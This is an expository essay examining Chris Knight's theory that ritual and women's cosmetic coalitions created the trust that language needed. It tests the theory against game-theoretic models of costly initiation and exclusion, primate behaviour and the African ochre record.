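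In the next stage, which Knight and Lewis call reversal, people take a signal they developed to deceive an outside target and use it honestly within the group. Back in camp, for example, the hunter could make the antelope's call to tell the others what he had met. The 1998 account also moves from outward display to inward sign, but this version begins more plausibly, because antelopes cannot learn the group's fictions or complain about them. Reversal does not make the hunter truthful, since he can imitate an antelope in camp when he has seen none, and his companions, unlike the antelope, may be his rivals. Knight and Lewis accept that mimicry is not enough, and argue that language could not even begin to evolve until ritual had begun to create trust throughout the community.

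Their latest version is a book, *The Revolutionary Origins of Language* (Knight and Lewis, 2026), which gives women a revolutionary role at every stage. In this account, coalitions of women used laughter, song and dance to restrain men's capacity for violence, and so created the trust that language needed. Yale University Press scheduled the book for 27 October 2026. On 29 October, the Russian writer Vladimir Gubailovsky, in *Первое слово сказала женщина, и это было слово «нет»* ("A woman said the first word, and the word was 'no'"), presented it as a social alternative to Noam Chomsky's view that language arose suddenly from a single mutation. In his summary, language grew out of women's everyday work of keeping violence out of the group, rather than out of hunting or war. His title recalls the 1998 paper, in which men were supposed to understand from the women's dance that "no" means "no".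 Over the years, hostile display has become less prominent in the theory, and laughter and song have become more prominent. This makes the theory less dependent on costly display, because laughing together takes little effort.

### Can people hold a ritual before they can talk?

A ritual needs performers who turn up at the same place and know what to do. If they had to arrange this in words, ritual cannot explain how words began. Knight quotes a similar objection that the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner made to Rousseau's theory of the social contract. Gellner wrote that the theory is circular because it assumes creatures who can already imagine a future situation and bind themselves to act in a certain way when it comes.

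Gellner's solution, which he took from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, was that people dance before they understand their obligations. They dance round a totem pole until they are wild with excitement, and the group then impresses its ideas on them. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry replied that this describes what ritual does without explaining why groups teach good behaviour through ritual and myth rather than plain instructions. The easy answer in this case is that people without language could not have given one another instructions about promises or gods.

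Singing also shows that people can coordinate without a plan. Lewis found that the Bayaka sing in many parts, improvising and often switching between melodies. Knight (2016), in *Origin of language lies in song*, stresses that nobody organises this. The Bayaka have a language and have heard these songs all their lives, so their singing does not prove that people without words could do the same. But joining in with a rhythm or copying a neighbour's movements does not obviously require words.

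The objection is much stronger against elaborate rites. An initiation with secret teachings, assigned roles and a fixed date is hard to imagine without speech. The natural reply, as the word "coevolution" suggests, is that simple group singing made a few signs possible, these made more complex rituals possible, and so on. This gradual process fits awkwardly with Knight's belief that people must have established the rule of law all at once, because a half-enforced law soon collapses. He could reconcile the two by saying that ritual developed gradually until trust became beneficial in one small population. Then the revolution would be only the last stage of a long process, and most of what needs explaining would have happened before it.

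### Children who have paid nothing

Small children also seem to be evidence against Knight's account. A four-year-old speaks fluently and has been through no ordeal, yet adults look when she says there is a snake in the hut. They should ignore her if only people who have earned membership through an ordeal can expect to be believed.

Adults should heed even an unreliable child's warning about a snake, just as vervets do better to heed unreliable alarms. But they would be less likely to accept her word on who stole the meat or to let her pledge the family's help in a war. Knight's remarks about rites of passage apply to accusations and pledges like these, which require a speaker whom others hold responsible.

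Knight could also say that his theory concerns how language began. A child today learns it from adults who already trust one another, just as she can spend a banknote without knowing how the currency started. Knight also holds that people absorb their community's fictions from infancy through music, dance and art, and he regards pretend play as central to learning to speak.

These replies save the theory by narrowing it so that initiation affects only the authority to make certain statements, not the ability to speak. If children can learn words, metaphors and grammar before they undergo any costly ritual, their own participation in ritual cannot be what makes those features work. At most, the costly rituals of the adults around them maintain the trust in which they learn. That trust would be difficult to distinguish from trust that the adults maintain in other ways, such as by gossiping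 about liars.

### Talk among relatives

The biologist Tecumseh Fitch, who criticises Knight's theory in *The Evolution of Language* (2010), proposes that language began as honest communication among close relatives, particularly between parents and their children. Because relatives share genes, a speaker can benefit from telling them something useful even if they never return the favour. Suppose sharing a piece of information lowers the speaker's reproductive success by 1 unit and raises the listener's by 4. Biologists multiply the listener's gain by the degree of relatedness, which is ½ for a full sibling and ⅛ for a first cousin. Telling a sibling therefore brings the speaker a gain of 2 units, more than the 1 lost, while telling a cousin brings only half a unit.

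Shared interests among relatives explain why parents listen to a four-year-old, without any need for dances, ordeals or enemies. Following Zahavi, Knight replies that interests conflict even between parents and offspring, and that no animal can be sure at a given moment whether a relative's interests match its own. But this argument would also rule out communication between nestlings and their parents, who communicate despite their conflicting interests. Knight's stronger reply is that the benefit of helping relatives falls quickly as they become more distantly related, yet people everywhere talk to others who are much less closely related than cousins.

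Kinship and ritual may therefore explain different stages in the evolution of speech. Families could have developed a small vocabulary within what Wacewicz and Żywiczyński called an island of trust. That trust could then have spread as families sang and danced together and treated one another as brothers and sisters. Knight's theory would then explain how speech spread beyond the family, but not how it began.

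## Whether paying to join a group makes its members truthful

Beyond the family, Knight's theory relies on initiation to make people's words trustworthy. But the woman who reports bison over the hill was initiated years ago, and nothing she says today can change the pain she went through. Economists would call that pain a sunk cost, because she can't recover it and has no reason to consider it when deciding what to do next. If she would gain by sending the hunters to the wrong valley, a harsher initiation would not have reduced that gain.

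The step from commitment to truthfulness is the weakest in the ritual account. An initiation can show that people wanted to belong to the group, but they also want other things, and they may be able to get them by lying without losing their place. The threat of losing their standing gives them a reason to be careful, but they would have that reason even if joining had required nothing of them.

### Who pays to get in

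A small model shows what difference the price of joining can make. Suppose that membership brings each person a benefit *b* of 1 unit every round, in food and protection. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a person gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low for people who are impatient or who expect to die or move away soon. Membership is then worth

*b* + δ*b* + δ²*b* + … = *b*/(1 − δ).

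If joining costs *C* = 8 units and *b* = 1, joining is worthwhile only when *b*/(1 − δ) is at least 8, so δ must be at least 0.875.

Now give a member one chance to tell a profitable lie. The group finds out with probability *d* = 0.5, and if it does, it expels her for good. She has already had this round's benefit, so expulsion loses her δ*b*/(1 − δ), which is 7 units if her δ is 0.875. She does better to lie only if the lie would gain her more than

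*d* × δ*b*/(1 − δ) = 0.5 × 7 = 3.5.

The entry cost *C* does not appear in this formula, so the sunk-cost objection is correct on this point. The same woman would resist the same lies if the group had let her in free.

But the entry cost affects who joins. A man with a δ of 0.5 values membership at only 2 units and would not pay 8 for it. If entry were free, he would join and then lie for any gain above 0.5 units. In a group where a typical lie gains the liar 2 units, the entry cost deters him but not the woman. The ordeal in the earlier example also sorted people by how long they meant to stay. This sorting matters to listeners because patient people are both more willing to endure an initiation and more reluctant to risk expulsion by lying.

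Lie-Panis and Hilbe reach a similar result in *Cooperation investments*. In their model, a person can pay a cost before meeting a series of partners, each of whom decides whether to trust him. A partner who trusts him gives him 1 unit, and he can then give something back or keep everything. With the values they use for illustration, any cost above 0.25 units deters impatient people, because they care so little about the future that the chance to cheat their first partner is worth no more than that to them. Patient people find it worth paying up to 1.5 units. Between these limits, a partner who sees that someone has paid can trust him from the first meeting, even if half the population are cheats. At 0.25 units or less, everyone pays, so partners learn nothing from the payment. Partners also keep watching, and stop trusting anyone who cheats, whatever he paid at the start.

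Lie-Panis and Hilbe add that the initial effort may make people better at cooperating, as when a newcomer learns the local language or an initiation teaches a group's norms. People can go on using what they learn this way, so it is not a sunk cost. However, a group could teach its norms without beating initiates.

Requiring people to pay to join selects for patience rather than honesty. A patient schemer may see initiation as an investment. Even the man with a δ of 0.5 would pay 8 units to join if he could tell a lie worth more than 6.5 in his first round. He would also get that round's benefit of 1 and an even chance of staying on, which is worth 0.5 to him. A group that gives newcomers opportunities for large frauds may therefore attract the people it wants to keep out.

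### Starting again somewhere else

So far, an expelled liar has been unable to join another group. Suppose instead that a neighbouring group knows nothing about her and will admit her in the next round for a price *R*. If *R* is no more than membership is worth to her, she loses only δ*R* by being expelled, so she will lie for any gain above *d* × δ*R*. If the neighbours charge 2 units, this threshold falls to 0.5 × 0.875 × 2 = 0.875. If they charge 8, it is 3.5 again.

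In this case a harsh initiation does deter lying, because a liar who gets caught has to go through another one. The suffering she has already endured still gives her no reason to be honest. Since the deterrent is a second initiation, a group's protection against its own members' lies depends partly on how neighbouring groups treat newcomers. Even the harshest initiation will do little to deter lying if a neighbouring group takes in anyone who turns up.

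*Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation* (Carmichael and Macleod, 1997) describes a similar solution for pairs. In their model, people can leave a partner at any time and find another who knows nothing of their past, so a cheat can exploit one partner after another. A custom of exchanging gifts at the start of each relationship can prevent this, because a cheat has to buy a new gift for every victim, while an honest person buys one and keeps the partner.

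Corbett (2008), in *Gift Giving Between Computational Agents in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, sets out how expensive the gift must be. Let each partner get *A* in a round when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, and let someone who cheats a cooperative partner get *B*. If ρ is the chance that the pair live to the next round, the cost of the gift, *g*, has to satisfy

(*B* − *A*)/ρ < *g* < (*A* − 1)/(1 − ρ).

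Let *A* be 3, *B* be 5 and ρ be 0.9. A cheat gains 2 extra units now and has a 90 per cent chance of needing another gift next round, so the gift must cost more than 2/0.9, or about 2.2 units, to deter cheating. If it cost more than 20, people would do better to give no gifts and put up with partners who cheat. The lower limit follows the same logic as the price of re-entry in the group model, except that people in this game always know when a partner has cheated them, whereas someone who has believed a false report may never find out.

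The gift must also be worth less to the receiver than it cost the giver, and it must lose its value quickly, as flowers do. Otherwise a cheat could pass on the gift he had just received and would only have to buy one. Corbett notes that such cheats could take over the population. An initiation scar could fail for a similar reason. Nobody can pass on the pain of getting one, but if several groups accept the same scar as proof of commitment, a liar who has endured that pain once can move among them without enduring it again.

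### Paying one's dues

On the internet, people can start again with a few keystrokes. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who told an online support group that she had an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members discovered she was lying, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. They found her out too, so she joined another group, where she was last heard saying that she was dying of AIDS. After a similar deception, a group for parents of premature babies began checking that its members were such parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

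In Friedman and Resnick's model, people meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Everyone can look up the record attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established members, who sometimes cheat them. Anyone who abandons a bad name must pay dues again under the new one. One of their examples is fraternity initiation, in which newcomers do chores or accept humiliation. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement can sustain much more cooperation than this one. If people stay for ten rounds on average, dues reduce the average payoff by about 5 per cent compared with full cooperation.

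When people can leave their pasts behind, some mistreatment of honest newcomers is unavoidable. This is strong theoretical support for making entry costly, but it supports chores better than beatings, because the most efficient dues transfer a benefit from newcomers to established members, and a beating gives established members nothing useful.

A fee in money would waste even less, but it works badly when some people are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, losing a given sum matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. The fee would have to be over 100 to stop a rich person from cheating for a gain of 1 unit, but membership is worth only about 10 to a poor person. Pain may have an advantage here, since a beating hurts the rich as much as the poor.

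### The price of staying in

Many religious groups demand sacrifices for as long as people belong. *Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) tries to explain why groups with strange requirements and prohibitions succeed even if their members are perfectly rational. It assumes that members benefit more when others take part more, as singers do in a full choir. Such a group attracts free-riders, who enjoy what others produce without contributing. Rules that impose sacrifice and stigma can keep free-riders away, which may leave the remaining members better off even though they have to follow the rules.

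*Religious Clubs* (Carvalho, 2018) gives an example of a group without such rules. In the summer of 1967, students in San Francisco created a community that gave away food, clothing and medical care. The next year, people with no attachment to its ideals joined for the free food and rent, and Carvalho blames these free-riders for its collapse. He also distinguishes screening, which affects who joins, from substitution, which affects what members do. Under substitution, a woman whose religious dress makes her unwelcome at parties has fewer attractive ways to spend an evening, so she may give more of her time to the group.

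A continuing sacrifice can weaken the threat of expulsion, because an expelled member no longer has to make it. Suppose a group introduces rules that take 0.2 units a round from each member. A member would then lose only 0.8 units a round by being expelled, instead of 1, and the largest gain from lying that she would resist falls from 3.5 to 2.8. The rules make lying less attractive only if they raise the benefit of membership by more than 0.2 units a round. If driving out free-riders raised that benefit from 1 to 1.5, she would have 1.3 units a round to lose and would resist gains of up to 4.55.

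Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous group formation via unproductive costs*, tested the theory in a laboratory. Players could keep their money or contribute it to a group fund, where it grew for everyone's benefit. They could also choose to join groups in which the money they kept was worth less. In "high sacrifice" groups, a dollar kept was worth only 55 cents, according to a summary from Oxford University Press (2013). Free-riders tended to avoid these groups, while people who were willing to contribute if others did tended to join them. The groups produced more, and their members ended up better off. This is good evidence that sacrifice can bring generous people together and encourage them to give. But the players contributed money rather than information, so the experiment did not measure whether they would tell one another the truth.

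### Catching liars without a ritual

In every version of the model, the largest gain from lying that a member will resist is proportional to *d*, the chance that the group catches her. If the group never catches liars, that gain is zero for everyone, however much they paid to join. *Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making modulates anterior insular and cingulate cortex* supports the importance of detection with an experiment in which participants told more lies for their own gain when the researchers guaranteed them anonymity than when an opponent might catch them.

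Ritual keeps members truthful only if the group also detects and excludes liars, and harsher initiations can't make up for poor detection. If the chance of getting caught fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the initiation required for re-entry would have to rise from 8 to 40 units to keep the threshold at 3.5 for someone with a δ of 0.875. But membership is worth only 8 units to her, so she would stay out.

However, detection and exclusion may work without ritual. In Friedman and Resnick's model, when people cannot change their names, nearly everyone cooperates without dues. Members only have to refuse to cooperate with anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. People in a small camp are in much the same position. They know one another's faces and histories, so nobody can come back as a stranger.

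Exclusion may also be easier to organise than other punishments. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) points out that those who exclude a free-rider can sometimes divide his share among themselves. Suppose ten people share 90 units of meat equally and one of them contributes nothing. If the others expel him, each of their shares rises from 9 units to 10, so anyone who can expel him with effort worth less than 1 unit of meat gains immediately. People will be less willing to expel a liar who is a good hunter, since they will lose the meat he brings in.

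Finding out whom to exclude takes effort too. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) models this by having excluders give up some of their payoff to identify free-riders. Exclusion still prevented cooperation from breaking down in the model. But a free-rider's failure to contribute is usually easier to establish than a lie. For example, hunters who find an empty valley may not know whether the woman lied or the bison moved on.

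*Evolution of cooperation in costly institutes* (2021) describes a model in which people choose between a free group and one that charges an entrance cost with no direct benefit. Free-riders mostly choose the free group, so people who cooperate in the costly one can end up better off despite the charge. The costly group does better than the free one when cooperation is only slightly profitable, but worse when it is very profitable.

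A costly initiation might also help a group catch liars. In the model in *The social leverage effect*, patient people are more likely both to cooperate and to support the institutions that make others cooperate. If an initiation admits mainly patient people, the group may have more members willing to take the trouble to investigate and expel a liar.

### Groups of near-strangers

A defender of Knight can reply that trust is easier to establish in small camps. Knight notes that a ritual group can be far larger than a family or a network of people who exchange favours. Its members often have to rely on people whose pasts they don't know, such as a stranger who offers to guide them to water. The stranger's initiation is evidence that he values his place in the group, and he has more reason not to risk expulsion if joining a different group would require another initiation.

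The defender can add that people who keep track of liars by gossiping need words they can trust. Before people had such words, they could probably have excluded only the liars they had caught themselves. But they could learn something about a stranger from a scar or a dance without anyone speaking.

This is the best argument for giving ritual a role that detection and exclusion could not fill. But large groups also give liars more opportunities. Suppose 20 camps share one initiation, and a liar has to leave each camp when it catches him. If news does not travel, he can use the same initiation scar to cheat all 20, so an initiation that cost him 8 units works out at 0.4 units per camp. The camps can stop him only if they warn one another or mark him in a way others will recognise, so they still need to keep track of liars despite the shared initiation.

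### Loyal, honest and right

Knight suggests that members can trust all insiders to the extent that conflicts and divided loyalties no longer affect relations within the group, but few groups are that harmonious. Two initiated men may both be ready to die for the group yet want to marry the same woman, and either may lie to her family about the other. If the marriage is worth 20 units to him, a threshold of 3.5 will not deter him.

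Loyalty can even require deception. Knight gives the example of people planning a bank robbery, who must keep their plan from the authorities. A loyal member may also deceive the rest of the group, for instance by hiding bad news before a battle.

Some people may be honest without calculating what they would gain by lying. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue that evolution can favour "rationally irrational" behaviour, and that this may explain honesty and sincerity. The sunk-cost objection would not apply to such people, because they would tell the truth even when a lie was safe and profitable. But an initiation would have to distinguish them from patient schemers, who might be just as willing to endure it.

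Honest people also make mistakes, which matters to a listener who needs 80 per cent of reports to be true. Suppose 90 per cent of reports are honest, but only 85 per cent of those are correct because of poor light and distance. If the dishonest reports are all false, 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent, of all reports are true. The listener should then ignore the reports, even though most are honest.

If the group expels people for false reports without asking whether they lied, honest members may stop speaking. The woman has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, an even chance that the group will notice if she is, and 7 units to lose. She therefore loses an average of 0.15 × 0.5 × 7, or about 0.5 units, per report, and she will keep quiet about the bison unless she expects to gain more than that by mentioning them.

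Initiation may make some errors harder to notice. If ten people have each seen animals fall ill after drinking from a spring, a listener has good reason to avoid it. If all ten believe the spring is poisonous only because the same elder told them so at their initiation, their agreement adds little to his word. If he was wrong, members who trust one another may repeat his mistake for generations without anyone lying.

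## How the first rituals may have begun, and what the remains show

If ritual made words worth believing, the earliest rituals must have worked without them, unlike one in which an elder teaches initiates that a spring is poisonous. People must also have had some practical reason to take part. Knight and his colleagues suggest the reason was mothers' need for meat. The American anthropologist Terrence Deacon points to the hunting that kept couples apart for much of the day. John Watanabe and Barbara Smuts see an early form of such ritual in the greetings of male baboons. These scenarios imply very different dates, so evidence from bones, pigments and genes can count against at least some of them.

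### Mothers who needed meat

Camilla Power, an anthropologist who has worked closely with Knight and the archaeologist Ian Watts, starts with the evolution of larger brains. A large-brained child needs more food and more years of care than a mother can easily provide alone. The mother's own mother and sisters can help, and she would also gain if men hunted for her. But a man may leave more descendants by deserting a pregnant partner for a woman who can conceive.

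Power, Sommer and Watts (2013), in *The Seasonality Thermostat*, estimate that, with four or five years between births, only a quarter to a third of breeding women could conceive in any one year. In a camp with twelve such women, three or four could conceive, and the rest would be pregnant or nursing. Men cannot easily tell when a woman is ovulating, but menstruation shows that she may soon be fertile. A roving man could follow this cue from one woman to the next, and the pregnant and nursing women would lose his help.

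Power and colleagues predict that these women would advertise a companion's menstruation rather than hide it, because it attracts men whom they can put to work. Whenever one woman menstruated, her allies would redden their skin with blood or pigment, sing and dance, and keep men away from her until the men brought meat. Power calls such groups female cosmetic coalitions.

The paint can work even if it fools no one. A man who is willing to hunt but would lose a fight with a dominant rival does better among painted women, because they keep the rival out. He can also see from the dance how much support a young woman has. Ten women dancing round her prove that she has at least ten supporters, just as thirty Maring dancers proved that a visiting party had thirty able-bodied men. And once everyone treats ochre as blood, the group has the kind of communal fiction that Knight's theory requires.

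A fertile woman who joins in gives up something now for help later. Suppose a roving man would bring her 4 units of food this year, while the coalition would secure her 2 units in each of the three years when she is pregnant or nursing. She gets 2 more units by staying, provided that the others would refuse to help her if she left. If he offered 7 units, she would go with him. The coalition therefore has to notice and exclude defectors, but this is easier than catching liars, since everyone in a small camp can see whom a woman lives with.

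Observations of other primates support the idea that the timing of females' fertility affects how far one male can monopolise mating. In one long-term study of chimpanzees that Power and colleagues cite, the top-ranking male fathered nearly 90 per cent of the offspring when fewer than two females were in heat together. When more than two were, the top three males fathered about 30 per cent each. Langur monkeys near Ramnagar, in Nepal, conceive only between July and November, and several males live in each group. Near Jodhpur, in India, where people feed the langurs, females breed all year and a single male usually controls each troop. Observers cannot see menstruation at Ramnagar, but at Jodhpur it is visible in 89 per cent of cycles.

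Male langurs compete with females for food and do not bring them any. So the comparison with langurs supports the claim that fertility signals matter to males, but it does not show whether women ever used paint to make men hunt.

### Do women's cycles coincide?

In his book *Blood Relations* (1991), Knight gave synchrony a much larger role. He proposed that women's menstrual cycles synchronized with one another and with the moon, and that women went on a "sex strike" every month until the men came back from a joint hunt. He could cite a 1971 study by the psychologist Martha McClintock, which reported that the cycles of students in an American college dormitory had converged.

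Later evidence is against menstrual synchrony. The anthropologist Beverly Strassmann tracked menstruation among the Dogon of Mali, who used little contraception, and found no synchrony. Zhengwei Yang and Jeffrey Schank followed 186 women in Chinese student dormitories for about a year and found none either. Cycles of different lengths drift together and apart by chance, so two friends who compare their cycles for a few months can easily think they have converged.

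Births would not have stayed in step for long. Robert Foley and C. M. Fitzgerald objected in 1996 that births were three to five years apart, so a woman whose baby died would have had to wait years to conceive again in step with the others. Power and her colleagues conceded this and argued instead that births were synchronised by season. If births are confined to three months of the year, a bereaved mother waits at most 11 months.

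The cosmetic model avoids these objections because paint can make up for a lack of synchrony. It requires only one woman to be menstruating at a time, and it predicts more paint where women's fertile periods overlap less. However, the change weakens Knight's account. A monthly strike timed by the moon would have united all the women of a region, and perhaps created a community large enough to need a common language. A dozen relatives could paint themselves whenever one of them menstruated without forming such a community, and kinship already gives them some reason to trust one another.

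### The Eland Bull dance

An animal looking for a mate needs one of its own species, of the opposite sex and at a fertile time. In *The Origins of Symbolic Culture*, Knight (2010) argues that women who wanted to refuse men would have signalled the reverse of all three at once: "Wrong species, wrong sex, wrong time!" This communicates refusal clearly even though it is absurd as a description of a woman.

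Knight's main example is the Eland Bull dance, an antelope dance that some San groups of the Kalahari hold when a girl first menstruates. The girl stays in a hut while women dance round it, imitating the courtship of eland cows. In some groups an older man wears horns and plays the bull, while younger men keep away. People may say that the girl has shot an eland, as a hunter does. In his reading, the girl herself is the bull, so the dance presents her as animal, male and bleeding.

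Power and colleagues add that rites for a girl's first menstruation are among the most uniform customs of Khoisan peoples, the southern African herders and hunter-gatherers who include the San. Khoisan peoples also use red pigment most persistently at these rites. The match with Knight's formula is close, whereas a theory of hunting magic, for instance, would give no reason to expect the girl to be male in the ritual.

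One dance is weak evidence, though, because other customs suggest other theories. Power and colleagues themselves mention a San girl who reddened her best leather cloak to show men that she was menstruating, which seems more like an invitation than a refusal. Dogon women went to menstrual huts in plain view, and Strassmann argues that this helped husbands and their male relatives monitor the women's fertility. Genetic tests supported her argument, since men who kept the traditional religion were less often deceived about who had fathered their children. Someone who started from the Dogon could argue that menstrual ritual began as a way for men to control women.

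In the coalition model, the women attract men who will hunt and keep out those who won't, so the model can accommodate both invitations and refusals. This makes sense as a strategy, but it makes the model hard to test, because few customs involving red paint can count against it if both alluring and forbidding paint count in its favour.

Dapschauskas and Kandel (2025) note in *Derivatives of Ritual* that critics have often accused theorists of Palaeolithic art of selecting ethnographic comparisons that fit their theories. Relying on the Eland Bull dance carries the same risk, although they were not writing about it. The San have as long a history as anyone else, and nobody knows how old the dance is. Researchers could reduce the risk by choosing a worldwide sample of societies, and deciding what would count as a failed prediction, before they looked at the rites. Watts has compared Knight's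 predictions with a wider range of ethnography, but he helped to develop the model, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

### A marriage contract

Deacon put the beginning much earlier, more than two million years ago. In *The Symbolic Species* (1997) he linked the first symbols to a change of diet, when human ancestors began using stone tools to get meat. Mothers with infants could not easily hunt, so they depended on males to bring meat back. A male who did so needed some assurance that he was feeding his own children, and his partner needed some that he would keep coming back. But he could not hunt if he spent his days guarding her.

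Deacon's answer was that they needed something like a marriage contract, an agreement about who could have sex with whom and who had to feed whom. Such an agreement needs a symbol, because no index can express what people may and must do in future. Two mating animals show that they are mating, but not that everyone else must leave them alone next year. The agreement also needs witnesses, because the neighbours have to keep away and may have to take sides if somebody doesn't. This is a reason to make it in a public ritual.

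Deacon argued that ritual had a second use, as a way of learning what a symbol is. His evidence came from two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, whom researchers taught to use a keyboard of arbitrary signs. At one stage they had two verbs, one for giving solid food and one for pouring drinks, and four names for foods and drinks. Six signs make 30 possible ordered pairs, but only four were correct. The chimpanzees needed thousands of trials to learn which pairs worked and to stop using the rest. After that, they could add the name of a new food with very few mistakes. Deacon concluded that they had stopped treating each sign as a separate cue and had noticed how the signs related to one another.

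He thought ritual gives people a similar opportunity, because they repeat the same acts with the same objects until the pattern becomes obvious. One of his examples is a peacemaking feast among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hosts put away their weapons and lie in their hammocks while armed guests dance around and threaten them. Then the two sides change places. Nobody can point to a future peace, but each unanswered threat makes it easier to grasp that the performance represents one.

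Deacon explains how a mind used to indexes first comes to understand a symbol, which Rappaport and Knight mostly take for granted. But ritual may not be necessary for this. Children now learn words from ordinary talk, with plenty of repetition and hardly any ceremony. Their brains evolved for language, though, so Deacon can reply that the first learners needed more help.

There are more serious doubts about the marriage contract, because some animals respect one another's partners without symbols. When the zoologist Hans Kummer and his colleagues let a male hamadryas baboon watch another male with an unfamiliar female, the watching male usually did not try to take her, even when he was free to. These baboons have an easier problem, however, since the males stay close to their females and do not feed them.

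Power and colleagues think that mothers of the early human species *Homo erectus* would have done better without an exclusive partner. If a woman slept with several men, each might be her child's father and so had a reason to bring her food. They cite a comparison of monkeys and apes, which found that species almost always lost visible signs of ovulation while females were living with several males. If early humans lived like this, the problem Deacon's contract was meant to solve did not yet exist. Males and females of *Homo erectus* were closer in size than those of earlier species. This may mean that males fought less over females, or only that females had grown.

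Even if couples needed a contract, each partner could gain by agreeing to it and then cheating. Deacon explains why couples would have wanted a symbol more fully than why they would have trusted it. To explain that trust, he has to rely on neighbours who punish cheats, or on an act of acceptance like those Rappaport described.

### Baboons that greet

In a 1999 essay on Rappaport, the anthropologist Watanabe and the primatologist Smuts looked for the roots of ritual in animals that have no words, drawing on their observations of olive baboons in Kenya. The adult males of a troop have long canine teeth, compete for females, and have little friendly contact except when they greet. One male walks up to another with a quick, stiff stride, smacking his lips. If the second male responds, one of them may present his hindquarters and let the other mount him or handle his genitals. They separate a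 few seconds later.

These greetings meet much of Rappaport's definition of ritual, since they follow a more or less fixed sequence that the performers did not compose. A male who lets a rival handle his genitals risks serious injury, so completing the greeting gives the other male some evidence that he does not expect an attack. Young males, who were competing hard for rank, often broke off their greetings. Older males completed more of them and formed alliances to take females from younger, stronger rivals. Two old males, Alexander and Boz, took turns in the more exposed role almost equally, and they reliably supported each other in fights.

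Watanabe and Smuts argue that a formal routine lets males explore whether they can cooperate when neither can tell the other what he intends. Alexander and Boz fit this argument well, but they are only one pair, and they may have greeted smoothly because they were already allies. To show that greetings help create alliances, researchers would need to find that changes in how two males greet come before changes in how they fight.

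Baboon greetings weaken the objection that nobody could organise a ritual without language. Dapschauskas and Kandel point out that elaborate ritualised displays are common in many primate species, so simple ritual could easily be older than speech. But simple ritual cannot be enough to produce speech, because baboons greet one another every day and have no words. Their greetings involve two animals at a time, and no third baboon punishes a male who greets an ally and then deserts him.

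### Half a million years of ochre

Greetings and dances leave no remains, but pigments can last for hundreds of thousands of years. Archaeologists use "ochre" for a range of iron-rich rocks that leave a coloured streak. Those that contain a lot of the mineral haematite tend to be red.

Only the coalition model makes detailed predictions about the remains. It implies that the oldest symbolic remains should be red cosmetics, and that their use should increase as larger brains made motherhood harder. Power and colleagues expected occasional use from as early as 800,000 years ago, clear evidence from about 300,000 years ago, and a fairly abrupt change to regular use throughout Africa between 250,000 and 150,000 years ago. Knight, Power and Watts had published an earlier version of these predictions in 1995, when many archaeologists still looked for the beginnings of symbolic culture in Europe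 some 40,000 years ago. The predictions were therefore risky, and much of what archaeologists have since found in Africa supports them.

The broadest survey comes from Dapschauskas, Göden and colleagues (2022), in *The Emergence of Habitual Ochre Use in Africa*. They collected data from more than a hundred sites between 500,000 and 40,000 years old and found three phases:

| Phase | Years ago |
| --- | --- |
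| Initial | 500,000 to 330,000 |
| Emergent | 330,000 to 160,000 |
| Habitual | 160,000 to 40,000 |

The number of sites with ochre rose from each phase to the next. This could be because more recent sites survive better, so Dapschauskas and colleagues also compared sites that had ochre with sites that had only stone tools. The proportion with ochre rose too, reaching a third by about 160,000 years ago. By then people in southern, eastern and northern Africa were using ochre.

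The date fits the coalition model well, but it is less clear that the change was abrupt. Many sites have uncertain dates, so the team counted them in time slices and averaged the results, as Dapschauskas, Göden and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using a Georelational Spatial Information System*. This averaging can make a sudden change look gradual. Ochre at a third of sites is also some way short of regular use everywhere. However, *First identification of an evolving Middle Stone Age ochre culture*, a study of Porc-Epic Cave in Ethiopia, describes ochre as almost ubiquitous at eastern and southern African sites after 160,000 years ago. The two descriptions may differ partly because they cover different kinds of site, since hunters who stopped briefly to butcher an animal had little reason to leave ochre behind.

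The link between ochre use and brain size has weakened. Power and colleagues listed 11 older African skulls with an average capacity of 1,232 cubic centimetres, and seven early *Homo sapiens* skulls with an average of 1,445. They saw a steep rise at about the time ochre became common. But two of the seven, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, not 160,000 as the researchers then assumed, so some brains had reached nearly modern size well before ochre use became habitual.

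### Glittering rock

The oldest reasonably secure evidence comes from the Northern Cape province of South Africa. Watts, Chazan and Wilkins (2016), in *Early evidence for brilliant ritualized display*, re-examined collections from three sites there to check earlier claims of pigment use up to 1.1 million years ago. They rejected nearly all of the oldest claims but found definite, though irregular, use from at least 500,000 years ago and regular use within this small area by about 300,000 years ago.

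Much of the pigment was specularite, a glittering form of haematite, and people seem to have carried some of it a long way. At Wonderwerk Cave, pigments lay 140 metres from the entrance, where nobody could have seen them without a fire. People probably took the glittering rock into the dark to watch it shine.

Watts and colleagues compared the coalition model with a rival on which early displays took little effort but were honest, and found that the coalition model explained more of the evidence. However, specularite is dark red when finely ground, but coarse powder is purplish and sparkles. The sparkle is better evidence for display in general than for imitation blood, because men who wanted to look impressive by firelight, or a whole camp that enjoyed dancing, would have had as much use for it as a coalition of mothers.

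### Glue, leather and sunscreen

People may have used ochre for practical reasons rather than for display. They could have used it to treat hides, repel insects, protect their skin from the sun or thicken the glue that held stone points to wooden handles. There is good archaeological evidence for its use in glue, and experiments show that it helps keep hides supple and stops them rotting. *Unveiling the multifunctional use of ochre in the Middle Stone Age* reports another use at Blombos Cave in South Africa, where, between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, people shaped seven pieces of ochre into tools for working the edges of stone blades.

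Power and colleagues reply that practical uses such as making glue and tanning hides give people little reason to care about ochre's colour, yet at well-studied sites people preferred the reddest and most saturated pieces. Glue-makers and tanners would also have used whatever ochre lay nearby, but some early users brought theirs from far away. Treating hides takes large amounts of powder and hours of grinding, but most sites have yielded only small quantities of ochre.

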